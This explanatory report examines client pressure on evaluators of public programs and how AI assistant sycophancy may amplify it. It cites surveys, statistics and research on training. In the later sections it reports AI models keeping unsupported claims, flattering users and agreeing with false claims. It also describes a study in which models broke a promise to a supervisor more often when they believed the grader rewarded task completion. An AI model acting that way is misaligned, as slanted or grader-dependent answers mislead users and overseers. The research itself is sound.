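# Client pressure and AI sycophancy in evaluations of public programs

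## Who orders an evaluation, who writes it and where AI comes in

Program evaluation is the systematic assessment of a public program's design, delivery and effects. Governments, UN agencies and foundations order evaluations to find out whether a job-training scheme or an anti-corruption drive worked, for whom, and at what cost. The body that orders and pays for the evaluation, known as the commissioner or client, often runs the program too, and so has an interest in the findings. In surveys, evaluators report that clients sometimes press them for more favorable findings. Evaluators now also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot to read documents, sort interview transcripts, write analysis code and draft text. These assistants tend toward sycophancy, a shift toward what the user believes or wants that sacrifices accuracy or independent judgment. When the user is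 the client, or an evaluator who knows what the client hopes to read, client pressure and sycophancy both favor the findings the client wants. Even so, an assistant might worsen the existing bias, leave it unchanged, or help someone notice it.

The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance for British government departments, sorts evaluations into three main types. A process evaluation examines what went well and badly in delivery, and how local circumstances mattered. An impact evaluation estimates the difference the program made. This is harder because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the program (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe. Evaluators approximate it by assigning people to the program at random, by finding a similar group that did not take part, or by checking whether the evidence fits the chain of causes the program's designers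 expected. A value for money evaluation weighs benefits against costs, often as a ratio. It generally takes its benefits from the impact evaluation, so an overly favorable impact estimate makes the ratio too favorable as well.

Evaluations have two main purposes. They help managers improve the program and help later programs avoid its mistakes, and they show auditors, legislators and the public what the money bought. One report often has to serve both purposes, and the UK Government concedes that balancing them can be difficult. A manager who wants to improve a program benefits from learning where it fails, but would rather not have those failures in print when a spending review calls for evidence of effectiveness.

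### Who takes part

The commissioner sets the terms of the evaluation and pays for it. Program managers run the program and usually hold much of the data. The evaluator, either a government analyst or an outside specialist, conducts the evaluation. The public ultimately pays for all of this and can read the report if it is published.

Departments often contract evaluations out, partly because independence makes the findings more credible. But an outside evaluator is independent only of the program, not of the client, who controls the fee, the access to data and quite possibly the next contract. The contracts can be large enough to give a small firm good reason to keep the client. Elias Sagmeister, who has worked on UN evaluations for several years, writes in *AI Is Revolutionizing Everything. Why Do Evaluations Still Look the Same?* (2026), a commentary for the humanitarian network ALNAP,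 that a global UN evaluation usually takes 100 to 120 consultant days and costs 100,000 to 150,000 euros.

Client pressure doesn't require bad faith. The UK Government recommends that the policy team, meaning the officials responsible for the program, formally own its evaluation. The team's representatives also sit on the steering group, whose tasks include checking the analysis and the interpretation of the evidence. Involving them makes sense because officials can easily ignore an evaluation they had no part in. But it means that people with a stake in the verdict join the discussion of what the evidence means. The government also recommends independent peer review and openness by default, which help counter their influence.

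Other bodies keep the roles further apart. Several UN agencies have independent evaluation offices. In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the British foreign ministry (FCDO) plans to move from "purely demand-led evaluation" to a mix with more central direction. This may give individual program teams less control over what is evaluated.

### What evaluators use AI for, stage by stage

Good figures on AI use among evaluators are scarce. The closest recent source is the *2026 AI Survey* (2026) by APPAM, the American association of public policy researchers. Of 322 respondents in April and May 2026, 84% had used a general-purpose assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and about two-thirds used AI tools at least weekly. The survey was open to anyone, evaluator or not, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to respond. Bajraktari (2025) surveyed evaluators for the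 *Scoping Study on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Climate Change Evaluations*, and received 32 responses in mid-2024. The group was chosen as likely to have tried AI, yet only 32% had used it in their evaluation work. The two samples differ too much to yield a growth rate. Sagmeister's impression in 2026 is that most external evaluators use AI for document review, interview coding and drafting, "sometimes for more than they say".

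An evaluation begins with a contract and its terms of reference, in which the client sets out the questions, the likely methods, the timetable and the decisions that depend on the answers. The choice of questions already shapes the report. Asking "How did the program help participants?" leaves less room for bad news than asking "Did the program help participants?" In *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, a review for the British research funder UKRI, Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril (2025) found little evidence on AI in evaluation design. The UK Government suggests using AI to help sketch a theory of change, the step-by-step account of how a program should produce its effects. It also advises departments to write the proposed approach to AI into the specification.

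Somebody then has to write the prompts for the AI assistant. Perry, Moses and Pinter (2026), in *The evaluator's guide to generative AI*, describe how their consultancy, Itad, builds prompts around an evaluation's framework, with definitions, model answers and rules on format. For an evaluation of the Wellcome Trust's climate research awards, the team also used Copilot to develop the framework, over several rounds. Jasper, Wagstaff and Hansrod (2025), in *UK Perspectives on Program Evaluations and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed eight in-house evaluators at Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency, and discuss the benefits of keeping a prompt library. A library makes prompts more consistent, but any biased wording in a stored prompt goes into every project that reuses it.

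Evaluators then review earlier studies and program documents, and there are many examples of AI use at this stage. Between April and October 2024, the UN's System-Wide Evaluation Office mapped about 1,000 evaluations, a quarter of those that UN bodies had published since 2021. OECD's *Enhancing evidence use with AI* describes how the team listed themes, tested a language model's classifications on a sample of reports, revised the prompts repeatedly and then ran the model on the full set. Three people produced the map in eight to ten weeks. They had hoped to measure the model's accuracy against reports tagged by human experts, but the experts' tags varied too much, despite clear protocols. Anyone trying to measure AI bias will have the same problem, because without an agreed right answer, bias looks much like ordinary disagreement.

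Evaluators use AI in a similar way within single evaluations. UNFPA (2026), the UN's population fund, had Google's NotebookLM extract passages from more than 1,500 documents for an evaluation of its humanitarian work. It estimates that AI saved $12,000 on the whole evaluation, but adds that the resulting analysis "can be superficial". Nafizah and colleagues similarly say that models summarize long documents reliably but are much less reliable at synthesis across sources. Sagmeister proposes that commissioning offices run the AI review themselves and hire outside evaluators to look for flaws in it. This would be cheap and in many ways sensible, but whoever writes the prompts would then work for the client.

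At the analysis stage, much of the material evaluators work with is spoken, such as interviews. Itad used a tool called CoLoop on more than 50 interviews for its evaluation of the MacArthur Foundation's $154 million anti-corruption program in Nigeria. The transcripts needed only minor corrections, but the themes the tool produced were too crude to answer the evaluation questions. After several failed attempts, the team coded every transcript by hand and gave CoLoop one set of coded excerpts at a time, which worked. Powell (2026), an evaluator who now works on software for text analysis, reports that some colleagues instead ask AI to do the whole analysis at once, with requests as broad as "summarise these interviews".

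Two of Itad's other observations come closer to bias. Copilot's summaries of the Wellcome proposals sometimes showed what Perry and colleagues call a "meets criteria" bias, which blurred the differences between applicants who won an award and those who were only longlisted or shortlisted. In a separate project with about 450 grantee documents, they found the tools "eager to please", meaning that they picked out too many patterns. Neither observation is strictly evidence of sycophancy, because nobody tested whether the output changed with what the user wanted. But software that rates most proposals as adequate makes errors in the direction most clients would like.

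AI assistants clean numerical datasets and write or debug statistical code. The UK Government warns that without enough human oversight, this can lead to an inappropriate statistical model. Only a minority of researchers seem to delegate the work fully so far. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists by the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision (cited in PolicyViz, *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help*, 2026).

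Drafting is probably the most common use of AI and the least studied. Bajraktari's survey included only ten or a dozen AI users, two-thirds of whom had used it in the phase that includes reporting, more than in any other phase. For *Using AI in Evaluation*, Salihu, Nafizah and Jibril (2025) interviewed evaluators for UKRI and found that in some areas practice has moved faster than the published evidence.

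The client then reads the draft and sends comments, and the evaluator revises. There is almost no record of how evaluators use AI at this stage. The UK Government's table of possible AI uses has no row for drafting or for client comments, and neither Itad nor UNFPA describes using AI to answer such comments. UNFPA did hold a workshop in which its reference group reviewed the AI-supported findings, but the risk lies in using AI to rework findings to satisfy people's comments. Evaluators who draft with an AI assistant probably keep using it when they revise.

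Publishing a report raises the question of whether and how to disclose the use of AI. An annex to UNFPA's report lists which tools the team used and at which stage. In a post for the American Evaluation Association (2026), an evaluator with some forty years in the field recommends a one-sentence methods note whenever AI played a meaningful role. Norms are unsettled. Among APPAM's respondents, 91% want clearer standards for disclosure, and 38% say that their institution has no formal rules on AI. Later AI systems also draw on published reports. The UN Development Programme's search tool, AIDA, extracts findings and conclusions from more than 6,500 evaluation reports, and according to Bajraktari, country offices use it when they design new projects. An overly favorable conclusion in one report can therefore influence the design of later projects.

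### Some statistics, with one example

Impact evaluations rely on a few statistical terms, which one invented program can illustrate. Suppose 1,000 people take a job-training course and 1,000 similar people do not. A year later, 46% of the first group and 42% of the second have jobs. The *estimate* of the course's effect is the difference, 4 percentage points.

A different 2,000 people would have given a somewhat different number, so evaluators attach a *confidence interval*. For a difference between two shares, the usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

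4 points ± 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000), or about −0.3 to 8.3 points.

The interval's exact meaning is that if researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Loosely, these data fit anything from very slight harm to a large benefit.

Because the interval includes zero, this is a *null result*, which means it shows no clear effect, not that the course failed. With 20,000 people in each group and a difference of 0.2 points, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 1.2. That would also be a null result, but it would largely rule out an effect near 4 points.

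*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the course raises employment from 42% to 46%, a study with 1,000 people per group has only about a 44% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Reaching 80%, the customary target, takes about 2,400 people per group. The smaller study is underpowered, so a client can fairly object if the evaluator treats its null result as proof that the course failed, but a client who raised the same objection to the study of 40,000 people would be making an excuse.

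A *specification* is one set of analytic choices about the sample, outcome measure, controls and statistical model. Suppose the evaluator drops 100 trainees who quit in the first week, 28 of whom had jobs a year later. Of the remaining 900, 432 (48%) had jobs. The estimate rises to 6 points, and the interval, now about 1.5 to 10.5, excludes zero. But the two groups no longer match, because the comparison group still includes the kind of people who would have quit in the first week. The problem is easy to miss because the arithmetic is correct and it sounds reasonable to drop people who "never really took the course".

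### What it means for AI to amplify the bias

A report leans toward the client when it departs from what the evidence supports in the direction the client prefers. AI *amplifies* client bias when, under the same client pressure, an evaluator's report leans further with AI than it would without it.

In the first version of the training study, a client hopes to read that the course worked, but the evidence warrants something like "no clear effect, though the study was small". An evaluator working alone under pressure might write "promising early signs". If the same evaluator writes "the course raised employment" when working with an AI assistant, AI has amplified the bias. If the assisted report also has "promising early signs", it has the same bias as the unassisted one. If the assistant's draft has the confidence interval in the first paragraph and the evaluator leaves it there, AI has reduced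 the bias.

An assistant's effect has to be judged against what a real evaluator under client pressure would write without it. Showing that the assistant slants its output when a prompt reveals the desired result is therefore not enough, because the evaluator might remove the slant or might have introduced just as much alone. The definition of amplification doesn't depend on what causes the slant. A model that generally favors good news can amplify as much as one that responds to the client's wishes, although the remedies would differ. The larger problem is that nobody can watch one evaluator write the same report both with and without AI, so researchers again lack a counterfactual. They can randomly assign evaluators to work with or without an assistant, or settle for a partial answer, such as how much a model's output changes when the prompt reveals the result the user wants.

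## How often clients press evaluators and what they ask for

Evaluators reported trouble with clients long before they could use AI assistants, and those earlier reports are the baseline for judging AI's effect. In *Program Evaluators and Ethical Challenges*, Morris and Cohn (1993) asked members of the American Evaluation Association (AEA) about ethical problems in their work. Members mentioned problems with reporting findings far more often than any others.

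### What evaluators and clients report

The main American survey covers misrepresentation pressure, in which a stakeholder tries to have findings stated differently from how the evaluator thinks the evidence warrants. For *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) sent an anonymous survey to a random sample of more than 2,500 American Evaluation Association members. Of the 37% who replied, 42% had faced such pressure, 70% of them more than once. The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look more positive, or less negative, than the evaluator thought right. In nearly 40% of the episodes, the evaluator believed the stakeholder knew that this meant misrepresenting the findings. Evaluators reported that the pressure led to actual misrepresentation in 16% of episodes.

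Members who had faced pressure may have been more likely to answer the survey. But even if none of the nonrespondents had, about one in six of all the members sampled would have faced it.

A bigger limitation is that 42% is a share of evaluators, not of evaluations. Someone with thirty years in the field has had far more chances to meet a difficult client than someone on a second contract. If 30% of the pressured evaluators had one episode and 70% had at least two, respondents averaged at least about 0.7 episodes each (0.42 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2)). That would be at least 7 episodes per 100 evaluations if each person had done ten evaluations, or at least 1.4 if each had done fifty. The true rate could be much higher, because evaluators who answered "more than once" might have been pressured twice or twenty times.

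The share of repeat cases is surprisingly high. If pressure occurred at random across evaluations, and all evaluators had done the same number of them, only about a quarter of those who had ever been pressured would have been pressured again. Differences in career length explain some of the gap, but pressure probably also clusters around certain clients or fields. If so, an average effect of AI across all evaluations could be misleading, because many of them would have little pressure for AI to amplify.

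*Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?* (Pleger, Sager and colleagues, 2017) compares the American results with surveys from the UK, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, the main source of pressure was the person who commissioned the evaluation. Pleger and Sager's summary of the comparison in Social Science Space, *Prone to Pressure* (2016), gives the rate of repeated pressure as 70% in the American survey, 49% in the German one and 90% in the Swiss one. These figures don't rank the countries, because they leave out how many evaluators met pressure at all. The full comparison suggests that Germany is the most prone to pressuring evaluators, although German evaluators were no more inclined to give in.

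The British evidence comes from *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014), a survey of academics who had worked on government-commissioned research. Of the 357 academics emailed, 204 responded. The questions were about each academic's most recent report, which gives something closer to a rate per evaluation than asking whether something had ever happened. For that report, 52% had been asked to make substantial changes to their findings, meaning changes that would affect how the findings were interpreted or how much weight they were given. Of the 89 who described their reaction, 74% reached a compromise, 20% simply made the changes and 5% made none.

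The 52% isn't comparable with the American 42%, because a department can have a good reason to ask for a substantial change, such as the evaluator having misread the data. The survey also leaves out commercial consultants, who had not replied to the group's early approaches. A consultancy probably depends more on its next government contract than a professor does, so there is least evidence about the evaluators who may have the strongest incentive to please their clients.

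Evidence from clients themselves is even scarcer. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023), in *Don't you forget about me*, collected more than 55,000 email addresses of possible US clients but got only 62 usable respondents, about 27 of whom answered the questions on influence. That is far too few to estimate how common any kind of influence is, but these clients were reporting their own behavior. Of 27 clients, 17 said they had at some point asked evaluators to rephrase evaluative sentences, 8 to leave parts out, and 7 to make the presentation more positive. Seven said they had told the evaluators what results they expected.

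### How the client's wishes get into the report

A client who wants a more favorable report can usually influence it without asking for a false number. Eckhard and Jankauskas (2019), in *The politics of evaluation in international organizations*, list four resources that give a stakeholder potential influence: a say in what gets evaluated, control of staff and budgets, access to draft results, and access to the evaluators. In almost two-thirds of the 24 UN organizations they examined, the organization's own administration had more potential influence than its member states. They did not measure whether anyone used it.

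Clients can first influence an evaluation when its questions and design are set. When the British academics wrote the research questions themselves, 23% of their reports supported the policy, compared with 50% when government set the questions and 57% when the two sides wrote them together. Nothing later in the project made as much difference. Departments didn't choose at random which projects to control closely, so some of the gap may come from the programs themselves. For example, officials may write the most precise questions for programs they already understand well.

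Some of the academics described how a study's design can bias its result. One was running an experiment, but the department would not allow a realistic control group. Another said civil servants replaced the case-study sample with one more likely to include people sympathetic to the policy. If the client of the training study in the previous section had picked a comparison group with unusually poor job prospects, the estimate would have been too high even if the evaluator had done everything else correctly. An AI assistant that summarized the result faithfully would pass on that bias.

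Clients can also influence evaluators through their control of funding and data. In a simulation study cited by Eckhard and Jankauskas, Azzam (2010) found that evaluators were more willing to change their design to suit stakeholders who had more power over funding and data access. Only one of the 27 US clients reported withholding important information, so doing this openly seems rare, or clients rarely admit to it. A tight budget can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Among the British academics, 47% agreed that keeping costs down plays too large a role in the kind of research government chooses, and 23% disagreed. Cheap designs often rely on satisfaction ratings and providers' comments. The LSE GV314 Group and Page point out that these tend to make a program look better than a randomized trial does.

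The client also chooses who does the evaluation. The LSE group coded 215 published reports and found that 62% of those by government's own researchers were positive, compared with 58% of those by private consultants and 52% of those by academics. There were too few reports for these differences to be statistically significant, so they are at most a hint that the choice of evaluator matters.

Requests about wording are easier to see, and the academics' comments include many of them. One evaluator described an official who, four days before the final report was due, demanded an extra set of figures that he thought would make the program look better. When the analysis didn't show the program in the best light, he wanted it taken out. The evaluator refused, and the department's project team called or emailed four or five times a day until the analysis was removed from the executive summary. Several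 respondents, though, found research managers much easier to deal with than policy officials, and one said the managers sometimes saw themselves as protecting the research from their policy colleagues.

Many such requests carry weight because the evaluator hopes for another contract. Schmidli and colleagues asked clients what they had done when an evaluation disappointed them. Of the 18 who answered, four had at least once threatened to withhold future work, three had said that they could withdraw the contract, and two had asked for different results while implying consequences. Most clients probably never need to say such things, because evaluators can see that the client awards the next contract.

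Client pressure leads to self-censorship, which surveys are poor at detecting because an evaluator who softens a finding before the client sees it can truthfully report that nobody asked for changes. The LSE GV314 Group and Page looked for it indirectly, reasoning that if evaluators learn to please, departments should come to trust the experienced ones and leave them alone. Among evaluators with more than five government contracts, 84% reported no excessive contact from officials, compared with 71% of first-timers, but this difference could easily be due to chance. I don't think this is a strong test in either direction, since departments may leave experienced researchers alone because they are competent.

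Self-censorship matters when evaluators use AI because an evaluator who has guessed what the client wants can put that guess into a prompt, even if no one has made a request.

The surveys also can't show how far requests change a report. Among the British academics who simply made the changes that government asked for, 15% ended up with a supportive report, compared with 46% of those who had received no request. This is probably because critical drafts attract the requests, and many are still critical after the edits. Measuring the effect of the edits would require comparing each draft with its final version, but LSE GV314 Group and Page had only the academics' descriptions of their reports.

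### Do published results lean toward the sponsor?

Another approach is to compare published evaluations by who paid for them. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) did this for American school programs, using studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of vetted research. It compared programs' effects on test scores in standard deviations, which put different tests on the same scale. For the same program, studies that the developer had conducted or funded found effects 1.7 times as large, on average, as independent studies did. If independent studies found an effect of 0.10, for example, the developer's studies would typically find about 0.17.

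The figure is fairly stable across versions of the work. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes a 2019 draft with 96 independent and 73 developer studies, in which effects were 70% larger overall in the developer studies. The gap was about 80% for the 18 programs that had studies of both kinds. The comparison within programs is more convincing because it rules out the possibility that developers who pay for studies just have better products, but it covers few programs.

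There are several other possible explanations. Developers may leave disappointing trials unpublished, and Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The average published effect could then be too high even if every report were accurate. Developers also often write their own tests, which may match what the program teaches more closely than a general exam does. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) includes a review by Cheung and Slavin of 645 education studies. Effects were roughly twice as large with tests made by the experimenters as with independent ones, and roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones. Wolf and colleagues controlled for features of the studies and programs, but such controls are hard to interpret. If a developer chooses a test that favors its program, that choice is part of the developer's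 influence, and adjusting for it hides some of the bias. A developer might also give schools extra help during its own trial, and the pupils would then really learn more.

Applying the 1.7 figure to governments would be a mistake. A developer has a product to sell and can keep a bad result to itself. Wolf and colleagues point out that independent studies are usually funded by a government or foundation, which expects a report even when the results disappoint. Government money is therefore mostly on the independent side of this comparison. A ministry has more at stake when it evaluates its own flagship program than when it funds research on someone else's reading software, and the study gives no estimate for ministries evaluating their own programs.

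In the UN, sometimes a central evaluation office commissions an evaluation, and sometimes the unit that runs the work does. Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner (2023), in *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations*, compared 1,082 reports from nine UN organizations. They used a language model, about 89% accurate, to class each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, then calculated what share of the non-neutral sentences were positive. In executive summaries, the share averaged 55% when the operating unit had commissioned the report and 46% when the central office had. The gap was still 9 percentage points after they controlled for the organization and the year. In a summary with 60 non-neutral sentences, that means five or six more positive ones.

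Part of the gap may reflect differences in the work being evaluated. Single projects are easier to complete successfully than organization-wide strategies, and operating units may evaluate more of them. When Eckhard and colleagues controlled for the type of activity and several traits of the organizations, but no longer for each organization separately, the gap fell to about 5 points. It was also about 5 points in the main text of the reports. The gap may be larger in the summaries because clients care most about the pages that decision-makers read, but there could be other reasons. Who controlled the evaluation office's budget, leadership and agenda made no detectable difference, so the office's distance from the unit under evaluation seems to matter more.

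The EU requires member states to evaluate their Cohesion Policy programs, which pay for regional development. Asatryan, Birkholz and Heinemann (2024), in *Evidence-Based Policy or Beauty Contest?*, used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to rate the abstracts of 2,259 of these evaluations from −1 (highly negative) to 1 (highly positive). About twice as many scored above zero as scored zero or below. That alone is weak evidence of bias, because the programs may have worked and the model may have rated the abstracts too favorably. But countries with more favorable evaluations were not the ones where academic studies had found larger effects on growth or employment, even when the economists included only evaluations of programs with aims closely related to growth and jobs. This is stronger evidence, because overrating every country's abstracts equally would not affect the comparison.

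The same economists surveyed the evaluations' authors. *How to Make Evaluations of EU Cohesion Policy More Credible* (2024) reports that 71% of respondents described at least somewhat intense involvement by the managing authorities, the public bodies that run the programs. The analysis suggests that evaluations were more optimistic where such involvement was greater and where a few groups of authors dominated the national market. These correlations can't show what the same authors would have written if the authorities had been less involved.

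Even this kind of comparison is difficult for British government evaluations, because the departments that design policies also commission nearly all the evaluations of them. Vaganay (2016), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Government-Sponsored Policy Evaluations*, therefore selected 13 reports on pilot programs with null results and looked for seven practices that medical researchers associate with spin, which is wording that makes a result look better than the data support without misstating the numbers. Every report had at least one, but the seven include blaming a null result on low statistical power, which can be a fair explanation, as it was for the smaller training study. Vaganay also expected more spin where the government was more committed to a reform, but found slightly less where the reform's champion was more senior. Thirteen reports are too few for either pattern to be strong evidence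 about the effects of pressure.

### The case for listening to the client

None of these comparisons has a known right answer against which to check the reports, and the client is sometimes closer to the truth than the evaluator. Program staff know which office opened late and which dataset counts the same person twice. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019), an article in the *American Journal of Evaluation*, argues that evaluators should be as open to criticism as anyone else, provided that nobody asks them to distort their findings. Pleger and Sager (2018), in *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion*, likewise separate influence that improves an evaluation from influence that damages it.

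The US clients saw their own role this way. All 26 who answered the question had more than once given evaluators relevant information early on. Of the 21 who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with an evaluation, 81% cited its poor quality. About half of all those asked said that evaluators often don't understand the organization they are evaluating. Schmidli and colleagues suggest that closer contact makes clients more likely to use the report. They also suggest that it can sometimes make an evaluation more independent, because dissatisfied clients were more likely to interfere and better communication might prevent the dissatisfaction.

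That last step is speculative, because the survey was very small and clients have an incentive to describe their own requests as helpful. Among the British academics, those who wrote the questions jointly with government had the highest share of supportive reports. Officials may have steered those projects toward sensible questions or away from awkward ones.

Clients may also fail to notice when they are applying pressure. None of the 32 US clients who answered the question recalled an evaluator accusing them of it, although 42% of the evaluators in Morris and Clark's survey had felt pressured. Evaluators who want another contract have good reason not to complain, so clients can easily go on thinking of their requests as ordinary editing.

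## Why AI assistants lean toward the user

An evaluator who softens a finding usually has something to gain, such as the next contract. AI assistants tend to favor the user's view even though they have nothing to gain. In the smaller training study, for example, the estimate was 4 percentage points and the interval included zero, so it was not clear that the course raised employment. The evaluator pastes in a paragraph and writes, "This shows that the course clearly raised employment. Can you tighten it?" The assistant shortens the paragraph but keeps the word "clearly".

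*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) suggests telling sycophancy from harmless agreement by asking whether a knowledgeable, honest adviser would have said something materially different. Here such an adviser would have, because the interval doesn't support the word "clearly". A friendly tone alone doesn't count as sycophancy, and neither does agreeing with a user who is right.

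### How training comes to reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Companies then turn it into an assistant, often with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called the preference model or reward model, learns from many of these choices to score answers. The company then has the assistant write answers and adjusts it so that high-scoring ones become more likely. An answer can score well because it is accurate or because it has some other quality the raters liked.

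Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for those other qualities in 15,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which was closer to the user's views. They then fitted this model:

probability that a rater prefers answer A to B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

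Each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight raters seem to give the feature, and σ converts the sum to the probability that they prefer A. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the raters' choice. Raters also tended to favor truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

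Optimization can magnify a small preference among raters. Suppose two drafts differ only in that one agrees more with the user, and raters pick that one 56 times out of 100. A preference model that has learned this preference will score the agreeable draft slightly higher every time, and training the assistant hard to maximize that score could make it agree nearly every time.

The results were mixed, because preference models reward many things at once. When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, to choose the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. But some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was also sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training probably contributes as well.

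Newer work from Meta suggests that raters are less to blame for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in a set gathered across five countries. Raters often favored agreement most where the user was right. Even so, a model trained on many such cases might learn to agree with users in general, and the Meta team didn't test this by training models on the data.

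Companies also use AI models as raters, which can introduce the same bias through the grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write instructions that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time under such instructions, compared with 36.9% under instructions that favored the opposite values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

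The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing within days. The new version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the company had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it and OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so the company released the update. A government that chose its evaluators by client satisfaction would make much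 the same mistake.

Recent work suggests that training can also teach a model to please whoever grades it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the research group Apollo studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

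The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe a product evaluators use. But the experiment suggests that some good behavior may depend on what a model has learned about its grader. If so, an assistant could be candid when it appears to be tested for honesty and less candid with a client who seems to want good news.

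### Which kinds of sycophancy matter in a report

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviors, some of which are riskier for an evaluator than others. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or implicit.

The most studied behavior is explicit agreement with a false claim, which 44 of the papers cover. If a client says the course raised employment by 6 points and the assistant repeats this when the estimate is 4 points, the report is wrong. The error is serious, but a reader can find it by comparing the sentence with the results table.

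A slanted framing is harder to catch. If a user asks why the course succeeded, an assistant may list good teaching and strong links with employers, both accurate, without mentioning that the study found no clear effect. Ye and colleagues count 11 papers on leaving a user's flawed premise uncorrected and 16 on favoring the user's opinion through selective evidence, hedging or omission. This kind of sycophancy probably matters most for evaluation reports, because they consist far more of choices about what to include and emphasize than of claims that can be marked true or false.

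Withholding criticism matters almost as much when the assistant reviews a draft. An evaluator who asks for comments may get notes on style but nothing about a missing confidence interval. Only five of the papers cover assistants putting the user's comfort ahead of feedback. Praise is the least important kind of sycophancy because it doesn't normally end up in the report, though it could make the evaluator less careful.

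Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem in current AI systems. On a scale from −3 to +3, the experts rated implicit and explicit deference to a user's position as about equally sycophantic (1.20 and 1.13). But they rated implicit deference to the user as a person, such as softening feedback, close to neutral (0.14). Developers who share this view could test a model thoroughly for sycophancy without checking whether it points out flaws in a draft.

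Reducing an assistant's flattery may not make it agree less with the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of several open models as they answered simple arithmetic and factual questions. It found separate patterns for praise, for agreement with false claims and for agreement with true ones. Strengthening or weakening one pattern barely changed the other two behaviors. Drafting a report is much more complicated than answering such questions, but an evaluator still shouldn't take a dry tone as a sign of independence.

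### When it is reasonable to move toward the user

An assistant should give some weight to its user's opinions, because they can be evidence. Bayes' rule gives how much an opinion should change a belief. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a course worked, or odds of 1 to 1, and the program manager then says that it did. If the manager would say this 90% of the time when a course had worked and 80% of the time when it had not, the analyst should multiply the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability only to about 53%. The analyst should respond much more strongly if the manager reports that the dataset counts some people twice, because the analyst can check that claim and a manager would seldom make it up.

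Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate the reasonable part of a model's shift toward a stated opinion from the sycophantic part. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as a particular end to a negotiation, in three versions of the same prompt. One contained no opinion, one said that a named stranger expected the outcome, and one attributed that opinion to the user with "I believe". They count the shift caused by the stranger's opinion as the model's response to evidence, and any further shift when the user holds the same opinion as sycophancy.

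The models differed greatly. For a question that started at 50%, GPT-4o mini's average shift would raise the probability to 58% with the stranger's opinion and to just under 60% with the user's, so most of the shift came from being given any opinion at all. A small Llama model's average shift would lower it to 48% with the stranger's opinion but raise it to 63% with the user's.

This comparison works well for negotiations between strangers, where the user has no special knowledge, but less well for a program manager, who may know far more about the program than a stranger does and has far more reason to give a slanted account. A larger shift toward the manager's view could be sensible, or it could be the deference the evaluator is worried about. Atwell and colleagues also found that sycophancy could reduce a model's error when the model had been responding too weakly to the evidence and the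 user's opinion happened to push it in the right direction. An assistant can therefore give an accurate answer without having reached it independently.

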